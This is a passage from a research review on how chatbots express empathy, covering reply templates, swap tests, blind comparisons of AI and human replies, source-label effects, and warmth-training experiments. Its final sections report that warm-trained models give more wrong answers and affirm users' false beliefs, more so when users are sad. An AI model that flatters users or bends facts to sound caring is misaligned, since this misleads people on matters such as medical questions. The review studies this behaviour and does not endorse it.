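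The comparison is also uneven because each model is a single source, while the human replies come from 27 freelancers and many Reddit users. Any one person might be quite repetitive even if people as a group are not. The freelancers wrote 10 to 17 replies each, so it should be possible to compare each person's replies with one another. Individual repetition would not explain the whole result, because three separate families of models share the same habits and the 27 freelancers evidently don't.

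Only the models were asked to keep their replies to 100 to 150 words, and a tight limit might push any writer towards the essentials. The limit can't be the main explanation for GPT-4 Turbo, though, because it averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers, and the template still matched 83.2% of its replies.

All the replies were single messages to a stranger who would not write back, so questions were less useful than they would be in a conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the same ten tactics to longer chats, in which models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns and human supporters in 42%. The near-absence of questions in Study 1 was therefore partly due to the format. The models still repeated tactics more than people did, reusing a tactic in the next turn 50% to 56% of the time, compared with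 27% for people. Part of that gap follows from heavy use, since a model that gives advice in most turns will often give it in two consecutive turns. But the models were also much less likely to use a tactic when the previous turn had lacked it, so heavy use does not explain the whole gap.

Those chats came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the six models in the template study are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not describe current chatbots. Reply patterns can change between versions. The template matched 90.1% of Qwen2.5's replies and 59.9% of Qwen3's, although the posts and labelling also changed, which may account for some of the difference.

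### From a template to a lack of understanding

It's tempting to conclude that a model with a template doesn't understand the person it is answering. The trouble is that a fixed order can hold very different content. Here are two replies to the user who failed the driving test, and both have the sequence XVPA:

| Tactic | Generic reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." | "I'm so sorry." |
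| Validation | "Your feelings are completely normal." | "Anyone would hate to fail with a parent waiting." |
| Paraphrasing | "You're going through a difficult time." | "It sounds as though you feel you wasted his day." |
| Advice | "Try to be kind to yourself." | "You could ask him tonight whether he minded." |

The template matches both replies completely, but only the specific one depends on what the user wrote. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the models give everyone the same reply, noting that the models often refer back to the user's post.

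The models' high rate of paraphrasing doesn't settle whether their replies are scripted. The instructions for Claude include an example in which "you're going through that" counts as paraphrasing, and those words would suit almost anyone in trouble. A paraphrase might contain a good guess about what hurts the person most, or it might only repeat what they said, as ELIZA did.

Trained people also follow routines. The ESConv strategies come from Clara Hill's model of helping, which moves from exploration to insight to action. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scores people on whether they encourage the other person to say more, validate emotions and paraphrase, and tests whether coaching improves their performance. Learning these habits does not mean that a student has stopped understanding people. Training may explain why the template fits the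 psychology graduates six times as often as the Reddit users, though the two groups also had different tasks.

Mental health training doesn't always put more of the template's ingredients into replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), participants read replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. The participants rated replies from mental health professionals slightly lower than those from untrained people on emotional validation, and about the same on taking the other person's perspective.

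Gueorguieva and colleagues argue more carefully that a model using the same template across many contexts must be ignoring some features of the situation, and that this could contribute to sycophancy, where a chatbot affirms whatever the user believes. This is plausible, but the posts they studied differed mainly in topic. All of them came from people looking for support, and it may be reasonable to begin by acknowledging the problem whether it concerns work or a relationship. A stronger test would vary what the person needs. If the model followed the same steps with someone who wanted a phone number, someone who wanted to rant and someone with a dangerous plan, it would be failing to adapt to their needs.

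Some evidence suggests that models adjust how they offer support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) divides supportive behaviour into soothing, reframing and endorsing the user's view. The mix changed with the model's persona and with how the user asked for help, though a model could vary the mix and still sound formulaic.

The reply about video games is partly specific and partly generic. It mentions the game, the rage and the self-harm, so it would make no sense to someone going through a divorce. But its advice to breathe deeply, exercise and talk to a friend would suit nearly any problem with anger. The reply recommends professional help only in its sixth tip and contains no questions about the self-harm.

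### What a swap test would show

A swap test would separate the order of a reply from its content. Researchers would collect replies to many users, give each reply to a different user's message, and ask judges how well it fits. The judges would see original and swapped pairs in random order, without knowing which were which. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how the results might look for two chatbots with the same template:

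| Chatbot | Reply with its own message | Reply with another user's message | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly generic | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Mostly specific | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The first chatbot's replies hardly depend on the user, while the second's clearly do. Counting tactics could not reveal this difference, because swapping the replies leaves the tactics in them unchanged.

The difficulty of the test depends on whose replies are swapped. If one user failed a driving test and the other is getting divorced, the words "driving test" are enough to show which user a reply was written for, and a program that merely copied nouns would pass. A harder version would swap replies between two people who had both failed a driving test, one with a parent waiting and one alone. The hardest would use two people with the same story and different feelings, one embarrassed and the other relieved. A reply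 that fits the embarrassed user but not the relieved one must depend on the feeling, not just the event.

Even then, the test would show only that the reply depends on the message. A chatbot that always named the wrong feeling would produce a large drop if the wrong feeling changed from user to user and the judges didn't notice the mistake, so the ratings of the original pairs matter too. A small drop isn't always bad, since "I'm so sorry" may be the best thing to say to many different people.

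Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, ran something close to a swap test on a classifier rather than on readers. They put stock phrases such as "I know how you feel" and "What happened?" into replies in 1,000 casual conversations and 1,000 technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The EPITOME classifier detected an emotional reaction in 997 of the casual replies and 992 of the technical ones. It detected an interpretation in 695 casual and 444 technical replies when the researchers chose at random among three phrases, and in 990 and 989 when they always used "I feel the same way".

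A few of these insertions might have been harmless, since "What happened?" is a normal thing to ask about a broken computer. But an expression of sympathy in the middle of a software problem shouldn't count as empathy 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that future tests include a case in which someone announces a promotion and receives condolences. The experiment doesn't show whether current chatbots write replies like that, but it does mean that an EPITOME score can't detect them.

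*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot's support suits the person over a whole conversation. The chatbot talks to simulated users whose personas give them different needs, and its scores depend partly on whether the conversation moves each user in a direction that suits those needs. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues object to scores that reward stronger emotional expression, because an intense reply can still miss what the person needs.

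### Measuring specificity directly

Raters can also distinguish generic from specific understanding. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) does this for comments on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A comment gets 0 if it conveys no understanding of the poster, 1 if the understanding is generic and 2 if it is specific. "That sounds really hard", which should count as strong in EPITOME, should therefore get only a 1. The scale still has a weakness, because a comment can get a 2 just by paraphrasing the poster's experience.

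*MATE* (2025), in which 29 Korean participants assessed GPT-4o's replies, likewise treats formulaic tone and generic validation as separate failures. The distinction is useful because making a reply sound more casual doesn't necessarily make it more specific. To address both failures, the researchers had the model criticise and rewrite each draft before showing it.

Researchers were concerned about generic replies before the current models appeared. In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 earlier systems and found that their evaluations tended to rely on a single empathy score. They imagined a program that answers good news with "I'm happy to hear that" and bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that". If each judge sees only one exchange, every reply will seem empathetic, relevant and fluent, and the judges won't notice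 that the program has only two replies.

They then analysed nine systems on 5,255 turns from a set of conversations between crowdworkers, using four kinds of measure:

- Specificity, from how rare the words in a reply are.
- Reflection, from a model that scores how far a reply reflects what the person said.
- Word choice, from how closely the emotional strength of the reply matches that of the message.
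- Diversity, from how often the system reuses phrases and whole replies.

The specificity measure has a simple formula. For a word w that appears in c of the R replies in a dataset:

IDF(w) = log(R / c)

The result is then rescaled so that the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1. A reply's score is the average over its words. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 replies, with the most common word in all of them and the rarest in one. Then "sorry" scores 0.25 if it is in 1,000 replies, and "roundabout" scores 0.75 if it is in 10.

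All nine systems scored below people on specificity, and most scored lower than a basic system from 2019 or at most 0.005 above it. Several were also extremely repetitive. People gave 5,201 different replies to the 5,255 prompts, while CEM gave 795 and KEMP gave 925. Other systems were much less repetitive, including EmoCause, which gave 4,795. These were small systems trained on one dataset, and as a description of chatbots the numbers are only of historical interest.

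The measures are still useful, but they measure different things. Rare words make a reply unusual without making it relevant, and "roundabout" scores 0.75 whatever the user wrote. If researchers swapped all the replies between users, the specificity and diversity scores would stay the same, but the scores for reflection and word choice could change because they depend on the user's message. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would need a study with human judges before anyone used them as a benchmark.

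### Wording that conveys understanding

If specificity matters, it should affect whether people seem to be understood. The customer-support study by Xu and Jiang, which covered 16 things that an utterance might express, offers some evidence. Expressing sympathy went with a rise of only 0.07 points in perceived understanding. Clarifying something went with a larger one, and so did several other ways of dealing with the customer's actual problem:

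| What the utterance does | Perceived understanding when present | When absent |
|---|---|---|
| Explains something | 4.08 | 3.95 |
| Answers a question | 4.05 | 3.94 |
| Shows awareness of the problem | 4.03 | 3.91 |

Sympathy and apologies are easy to script, but it is hard to write one sentence that explains a refund or answers a question for every customer. The gaps are small on a five-point scale, but they are in the same direction.

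Perceived understanding also correlated moderately with the raters' satisfaction with the whole conversation (0.396). Perceived helpfulness correlated more strongly (0.580), and perceived sympathy hardly at all (0.099). Customers mostly want their problem solved, so sympathy probably matters more when someone is grieving or ashamed. The same people also gave all the ratings, which can make separate ratings correlate. Within these limits, the study gives developers a reason to work on what a reply says about the person's problem before adding another sympathetic phrase.

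## How readers rate AI and human replies, and what knowing the source changes

Readers can like a reply even when it follows a template. Most of the evidence on how people receive AI replies comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers collect messages from people with a problem, or write short descriptions of such people, and get one reply to each from a person and another from a chatbot. They remove anything that reveals the author, and readers then rate how empathetic each reply seems, which gives a measure of perceived empathy.

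The readers are often bystanders, such as paid online participants who read about a stranger's problem. Some studies use experts, such as doctors, and others ask patients to rate answers to other patients' questions or ask bystanders to imagine that the problem is theirs. Few studies ask the person who wanted support, which is a weakness because experts' ratings barely agreed with recipients' ratings in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

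### Doctors on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It used 195 medical questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. In December 2022, the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, which had been released a few weeks earlier and ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals then compared each chatbot reply with the doctor's, without knowing which was which, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

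The evaluators also rated "empathy or bedside manner" from 1 to 5. The chatbot averaged 3.65 and the doctors 2.15. People usually quote the share of replies with an average rating of at least 4, which was 45.1% for the chatbot and 4.6% for the doctors. The chatbot's share is nearly ten times the doctors', but the ratio depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the shares are 85.1% and 19.5%, and the ratio falls to 4.4.

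The most obvious objection is that the chatbot's replies were longer, averaging 211 words to the doctors' 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at doctors' replies of above-median length, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. But the longest quarter begins at about 62 words, so many of those replies were probably still much shorter than the chatbot's. These results suggest that length explains part of the preference, but they can't show which replies raters would have preferred at equal length.

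The published examples suggest that the evaluators rewarded more than sympathy. A doctor's short reply to someone with bleach in one eye began "Sounds like you will be fine" and scored 2.33 for empathy. The chatbot's reply began "I'm sorry to hear that", gave detailed instructions for rinsing the eye, and scored 4.67. The chatbot also scored 4.67 for its answer to someone who had run into a metal bar, although that answer explains concussion, lists warning signs and recommends rest without mentioning the person's feelings. EPITOME would probably give that answer few points or none. The evaluators may have taken thoroughness as a sign of care, which is reasonable when the rating question includes bedside manner.

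The setting also favoured the chatbot, because the doctors were answering strangers for free, without medical records or a continuing relationship. The evaluators were coauthors of the paper, and none of the people who had asked the questions rated the answers.

Readers in blind comparisons may also have recognised which replies came from AI. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators tried to identify the chatbot's 70 replies. One identified 69 and the other two identified all 70. If readers can recognise AI writing this easily, their blind ratings already reflect their opinions of AI.

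To address the objection about coauthors, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, gave 65 of the same questions to 1,454 online participants, who imagined being the patient. They still rated the chatbot higher, by 0.65 to 1.07 points depending on the analysis, compared with 1.5 points in the original study.

Eleven research assistants, who did not know that AI was involved, also coded what the replies contained. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies sounded, with the doctors scoring 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot offered more validation and reassurance. It also scored higher for personalised language and active listening (2.41 against 1.56), so its lead didn't come only from stock expressions of sympathy.

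Newer models do well on this kind of task too. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with replies by Reddit users tagged as physicians. The physicians' replies drew significantly more negative ratings in nine of ten areas, including empathy. Gemini also did better than GPT-5 on empathy, so a result for one chatbot may not hold for another.

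### Pooled results

In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies of how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. They conclude that readers rate AI's wording as more empathetic than people's, but rate a text lower if they believe AI wrote it. According to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, which summarises the review for psychology lecturers, many of the studies are too short to resemble a human relationship.

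To combine results from different rating scales, reviewers convert each one to a common unit. A usual choice is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ratings' spread:

g = J × (average for AI − average for humans) / SD

SD is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. J corrects for small samples and is usually just under 1. With 20 ratings in each group, for example, it is 0.98.

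Suppose that ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1. If the human replies average 3.00 and the AI replies average 3.50, g is about 0.5. If the ratings also follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply will be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Thirteen studies, including one of those two, had data suitable for pooling, and the pooled difference was 0.87, which can be read like g. With a difference of that size, the AI reply would be rated more empathetic than the professional's about 73% of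 the time. Howcroft and colleagues equate the difference with about two points on a ten-point scale, which holds if the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.3.

The average covers very different results. At one extreme, dermatologists beat ChatGPT by 0.99. At the other, ChatGPT beat a hospital's patient relations officers by 2.08 when answering complaints. Some of the details should make us cautious about the average:

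- Only one study used a validated questionnaire, which has ten items about empathy in consultations. It found a difference of 0.15, the smallest of all the pooled results that favoured AI. Most of the others relied on a single question that the researchers had written themselves.
- In only two studies were clinicians answering their own patients with access to their records. One favoured AI by 0.48, and the other is the study that dermatologists won by 0.99.
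- In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full-length replies beat those of surgeons and other staff, but its brief ones did not differ significantly from theirs.
- None of the 15 studies used ratings from the patient whose question it was.

Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in six. But later research points in the same direction. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* (Center to Advance Palliative Care, September 2026) describes a study in which people with cancer preferred AI's empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians. Positive language may have been one reason.

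### Trained crisis responders

Doctors on a forum are mainly there to give medical information, so it isn't very surprising that a chatbot sounds kinder. Crisis-line volunteers are a stronger comparison, because they are trained to support people in distress.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in all. They wrote ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and had GPT-4 reply to each. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from online participants chosen for their compassionate writing, and in the other two, from five responders at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto.

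Participants rated whether each reply reflected the person's emotional state, was compassionate and was impersonal (which lowered its score). In the third experiment, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the crisis responders averaged 3.47. Participants who didn't know the sources rated GPT-4 0.83 points higher and chose its reply as better 74% of the time. Those who knew the sources rated it 0.38 points higher and chose its reply 62% of the time.

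The fourth experiment showed all 58 participants the true sources and broke the ratings down further:

| How far the reply was... | GPT-4 | Crisis responders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 3.24 | 2.69 | 0.55 |
| Validating | 3.54 | 3.24 | 0.30 |
| Understanding | 3.23 | 2.99 | 0.24 |

GPT-4's lead was largest for caring and smallest for understanding. Even the understanding score partly measures wording, since it covers whether a reply paraphrases the experience, asks for more detail and expresses understanding.

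The "expert humans" in the title were five volunteers who wrote all the expert replies and had been trained for telephone calls. On the phone they can use their tone of voice, wait, and ask what happened next, none of which is possible in a single written message. They also did no better than the untrained writers from the earlier experiments. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could write short messages that bystanders rated higher than these volunteers' messages, but those ratings can't show whether it would do better on an actual crisis line.

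### What the label does

Researchers can label a reply with its true source or a false one. True labels let them measure how people respond when they know whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. If researchers also use false labels, they can present the same text as AI-written and as human-written, which lets them separate the effect of the label from that of the wording.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both whether a person or an AI wrote a reply and which of the two the label named. Participants described a complex situation from their own lives and rated the reply they received. The AI's replies made them feel more heard and understood than human replies did, and participants also rated them as more accurate. But an AI label made participants feel less heard, whoever had written the reply. With true labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out,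 and participants felt equally heard by the AI and by the human.

Ruben and colleagues used the same four combinations for the Reddit replies. These are the average empathy ratings, out of 5:

| Who wrote the reply | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The wording changed scores by about one point (down a column), roughly three times the effect of the label, which was about 0.3 (across a row). With true labels, the chatbot scored 3.30 and the physicians 2.58, so the chatbot still led here.

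The researchers excluded about 40% of the people they recruited, including anyone who couldn't correctly say who had supposedly written the reply. Of those who remained, 978 had been told that a physician wrote the reply and only 476 that a chatbot did. If people misidentified the source more often when told it was a chatbot, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

The studies' results probably differ more because of the human replies than because of the label. A chatbot can lose a few tenths of a point when labeled as AI and still outscore hurried forum comments, but replies from people writing specifically to comfort someone are harder to beat.

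Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how a reply's label affects readers. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people shared emotional situations and received AI-generated replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect held for short and long replies, different response delays and different language models. Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a "human" reply rated it lower.

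One of these studies varied the kind of empathy. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the researchers prompted the AI to show understanding of the person's feelings, to share those feelings, or to express concern and a wish to help. The label made almost no difference to the replies that showed understanding, but it mattered for the other two kinds. People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine understands their situation, but less willing to accept that it feels for them.

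Telling readers that a human was also involved doesn't necessarily remove the penalty for AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about a thousand people read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. They rated the advice labelled "human" as more empathic than the advice labelled "AI" by 0.27 standard deviations, and more empathic than the advice with the joint label by 0.26. With a difference of 0.27, a reply labelled "human" would be rated more empathic than one labelled "AI" about 58% of the time. This disadvantage for AI is real, but much smaller than the pooled advantage of 0.87 that Howcroft and colleagues found.

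### Choosing a human anyway

In most of these experiments, researchers decide which reply each participant gets, but outside a laboratory people choose whether to open a chatbot or call someone. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between decks of cards accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". After each choice, participants read a reply from that source and rated it on a seven-point scale.

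| Study | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 imagined misfortunes | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 20 imagined misfortunes | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 16 imagined events, half of them happy | Writers picked for their empathy, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
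| 4 | Six from the participant's own life | A different online participant for each person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The lead in Study 1 is for a combination of six ratings. The others are for empathy. The AI was GPT-4o in every study except the third, which reused material from Ovsyannikova and colleagues.)

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans is consistent but modest. The average participant in Study 1 picked the human deck between 11 and 12 times in 20 rounds. A quarter of the participants in Studies 1 and 4 chose AI most of the time.

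AI's lead over people in empathy ratings depends partly on who writes the human replies. AI led by more than 0.8 points when undergraduates wrote 40 replies each, but by only 0.18 when the human writers were carefully chosen.

Study 4 is the most realistic, because participants wrote about situations for which they wanted empathy and received replies several hours later. Letting them choose the source weakened the comparison, however, because they only rated replies from sources they had picked. Of the 140 who returned, 21 could not be included, apparently because they had picked the same source every time. The ratings therefore describe only people who were willing to try both sources, and leave out those who refused AI all six times and might have disliked its replies.

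Rubin and colleagues found a similar preference when participants could get an AI reply at once but had to wait for a human one. Many waited, expecting the human to understand them better, care more and make them feel less lonely. Some even chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, even though that person wouldn't reply.

People can choose a human and then rate AI higher without being inconsistent, because they are rating the words on the page but may also be choosing contact with a person. Habit could also play a part, but in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that people who used AI more often did not tend to be more willing to choose it.

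### Explaining the advantage and the penalty

Two things need explaining: why AI's wording scores so well, and why people mark it down when they know the source.

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, explains the good scores by the "wisdom of the crowd". When many people guess the weight of an animal at a fair, the average is usually better than most individual guesses because the errors partly cancel out. Language models learn from a huge number of people's writing, so a chatbot's condolences may be something like an average of human condolences, without the clumsy parts. One might expect such averaging to produce the common template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. Thornton describes the result as "a synthesis of human empathy" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

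If this is right, AI replies should beat most individual people's replies but not the best ones, and few AI replies should be terrible. AI's lead should also shrink as the human replies improve. The small lead in the third study by Wenger and colleagues fits this well. The result for the crisis responders fits less well, since bystanders rated GPT-4 clearly higher, but five telephone volunteers may not give the best written replies that people can. A more direct test would merge several people's replies into one and compare it blind with the chatbot's. If the merged reply did as well, pooling would be enough to explain AI's lead.

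The analogy is imperfect because guesses about a weight all estimate the same number, while a good reply depends on who is asking. An average condolence would not help someone who is relieved to have failed a driving test. Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of chatbot replies, which could raise the ratings even if pooling had no effect.

Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo. The comparison mainly supports an ethical argument that AI empathy may not be justified even if it has clear benefits. But it also suggests that if the comfort comes from believing that somebody cares, telling people that an AI wrote the reply should remove much of it.

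Studies differ on whether AI replies keep their advantage when readers know the source. In Yin and colleagues' study, which asked recipients how heard they felt, the advantage disappeared when replies were correctly labeled. It shrank but remained among the bystanders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' research and the recipients in Wenger's fourth study, so something in the wording evidently still appeals to people who know where it came from. None of these studies shows how long the comfort lasts.

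Perry (2026), in *Empathy as a predictive signal*, tries to explain the penalty. On this account, empathy from a person changes what we expect of that person. A friend who spends an hour on the phone with you after you fail a test will probably be there next time. Empathy that takes little effort or is automated is a much weaker sign of future support, so people value it less even if the words are identical.

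This theory predicts that readers will rate the same text lower when it is labeled as AI-written, and that the drop will be larger for expressions of care than for displays of understanding. It also predicts that people will rate a human message lower if they think AI helped with it. Rubin and colleagues found all three effects. But Perry was one of those researchers and may have developed the theory with these results in mind, so they are not an independent test of it.

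The main alternative explanation is a general distrust of AI, which Ong and colleagues mention as a possible cause. If this is right, people should also mark AI down for things that have nothing to do with relationships, and they do. In the study of medical advice, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, practically the same drop as for empathy. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, it also lowered ratings of quality and trust. But general distrust doesn't easily explain why the label barely affected replies that showed understanding, so both causes may contribute.

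A third possibility is that people believe AI can't feel or care, which Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe as a common perception. This would also produce a larger penalty for caring words than for understanding ones. Researchers could distinguish this explanation from Perry's proposal by varying the relationship. If empathy matters as a sign of future commitment, people should mind much more when a close friend uses AI to write a message than when a stranger does. If people object only because a machine doesn't feel, the relationship should matter less. The experiments so far have mostly used strangers, who wouldn't have offered future support anyway. The penalty still appears in those experiments, which counts slightly against Perry's proposal, although people might be applying a habit from ordinary life.

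In all four of their studies, Wenger and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than people had, even though they knew it was AI. This is also awkward for the idea that empathy is valuable because it takes effort, since people should then see more effort in human replies. Participants may have been answering as if a person had written the text, or may just have been judging its length and polish. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies than for AI ones. Visible effort therefore seems to count for more when it comes from a person, but the human replies in these studies often didn't show much of it.

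### From a good rating to an understanding author

These experiments support claims about how particular readers receive a particular text. It's reasonable to conclude that chatbots can write short supportive messages that strangers like, often more than they like messages by people who are busy, untrained or writing for money. A hospital that wants help drafting messages to patients could use that finding, provided someone checks the medical content. But the choice experiments show that the finding doesn't mean patients want a chatbot to write to them.

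Some researchers infer a mental ability from the ratings. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses* used a scale of perceived empathy to assess chatbots' answers to questions from young people with melanoma. ChatGPT averaged 6.36 for "understanding and trust" and 5.35 for "emotional responsiveness", which the paper says suggests "stronger cognitive empathy and perspective taking". But the scale measures how the answers seemed to raters, and answers could also seem more understanding than emotionally responsive because they were clear and calm.

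*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so an AI could plausibly qualify without feeling anything. But a reader's rating is mostly evidence about the communication, because a reply can convey understanding convincingly even when its author has guessed or copied the words from somewhere else.

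In the label experiments, the same chatbot replies averaged 3.65 when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The 0.35-point difference therefore came from readers' beliefs about the source, not from how much the chatbot had understood.

Recipients' ratings are somewhat better evidence than bystanders' ratings, because recipients know what they felt. If the user who failed the driving test reads "as though you'd wasted his day too" and says that this is exactly right, the reply has identified the feeling correctly, which is the first sign of attunement. But it may have been a lucky guess, or the chatbot may say the same thing to every user whose father was waiting. To find out, someone would have to change what the user feels and see whether the reply changes too.

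## Experiments that change the model's warmth or the user it answers

If empathetic wording reflects attunement to the user, it should depend on what the user needs. A sad user who asks a medical question may want a gentler reply than a cheerful user would, but both need the correct answer. Someone who has treated a friend badly may deserve sympathy, but not reassurance that they did nothing wrong.

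In these experiments, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Some make a model warmer and ask it the same questions as before. Others keep the model and change the user's feelings, conduct or identity. A swap test only moves finished replies between users, while these experiments produce new replies, so researchers can also check whether the facts change along with the tone.

### Training models to be warmer

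Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Qwen model and a Mistral model.

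To check that the training had worked, the researchers used a score that compares a text's probability after phrases such as "My friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. An empathy count would presumably have risen too, although the training taught the models nothing about what any particular user needed.

The researchers then put the same factual questions to the original and warm models. The warm ones made more mistakes on all four sets:

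| Questions | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.43 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions. One question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

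Next, Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

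The warm models' replies changed when the user was sad, as attuned replies should, but partly because they contained more factual errors. The correct answer to a factual question, such as whether coughing stops a heart attack, doesn't depend on whether the user is sad.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Any retraining can damage a model, so controls are needed to attribute the result to warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but the rise was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

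In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations, but with direct, emotionally neutral replies. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', which suggests that retraining alone didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. But a cold style is also concise and direct, which might help accuracy, so a fairer comparison would retrain the models without changing their tone.

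Shi and colleagues made that comparison with 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained three models on the unaltered replies and, separately, on warm rewrites. The table shows how each model's accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| Test | Llama 3.1: unaltered | Llama 3.1: warm | Qwen3: unaltered | Qwen3: warm | DeepSeek-R1: unaltered | DeepSeek-R1: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
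| Misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

In these nine comparisons, warm training did worse than unaltered training four times, better four times and equally badly once. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the problem is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth.

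The two studies are hard to reconcile, but they differ in ways that might matter. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and mostly different models. Their misconception and medical tests were also multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained mostly kept their scores on the standard multiple-choice knowledge test, so this format may miss the harm. On trivia, the only free-text test in the table, two of the three models did worse with warmth training than with unaltered training.

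A mismatch also doesn't easily explain why sadness widened the gap, since the retraining was the same whoever asked the question. Perhaps a damaged model is easier to distract. Testing this would require giving the models trained on unaltered replies the same free-text questions with and without the sad sentence.

Researchers can also test warmth by instructing a model to be warm. This leaves its training untouched, so forgetting can't explain a drop in accuracy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia accuracy fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. It scored highest on trivia when they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. But the instruction to be warm everywhere raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because the detailed prompt helped it reason. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm instructions could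 reduce accuracy, but less consistently than retraining did. Warmth can evidently reduce accuracy, but how much depends on the model, the task and the method.

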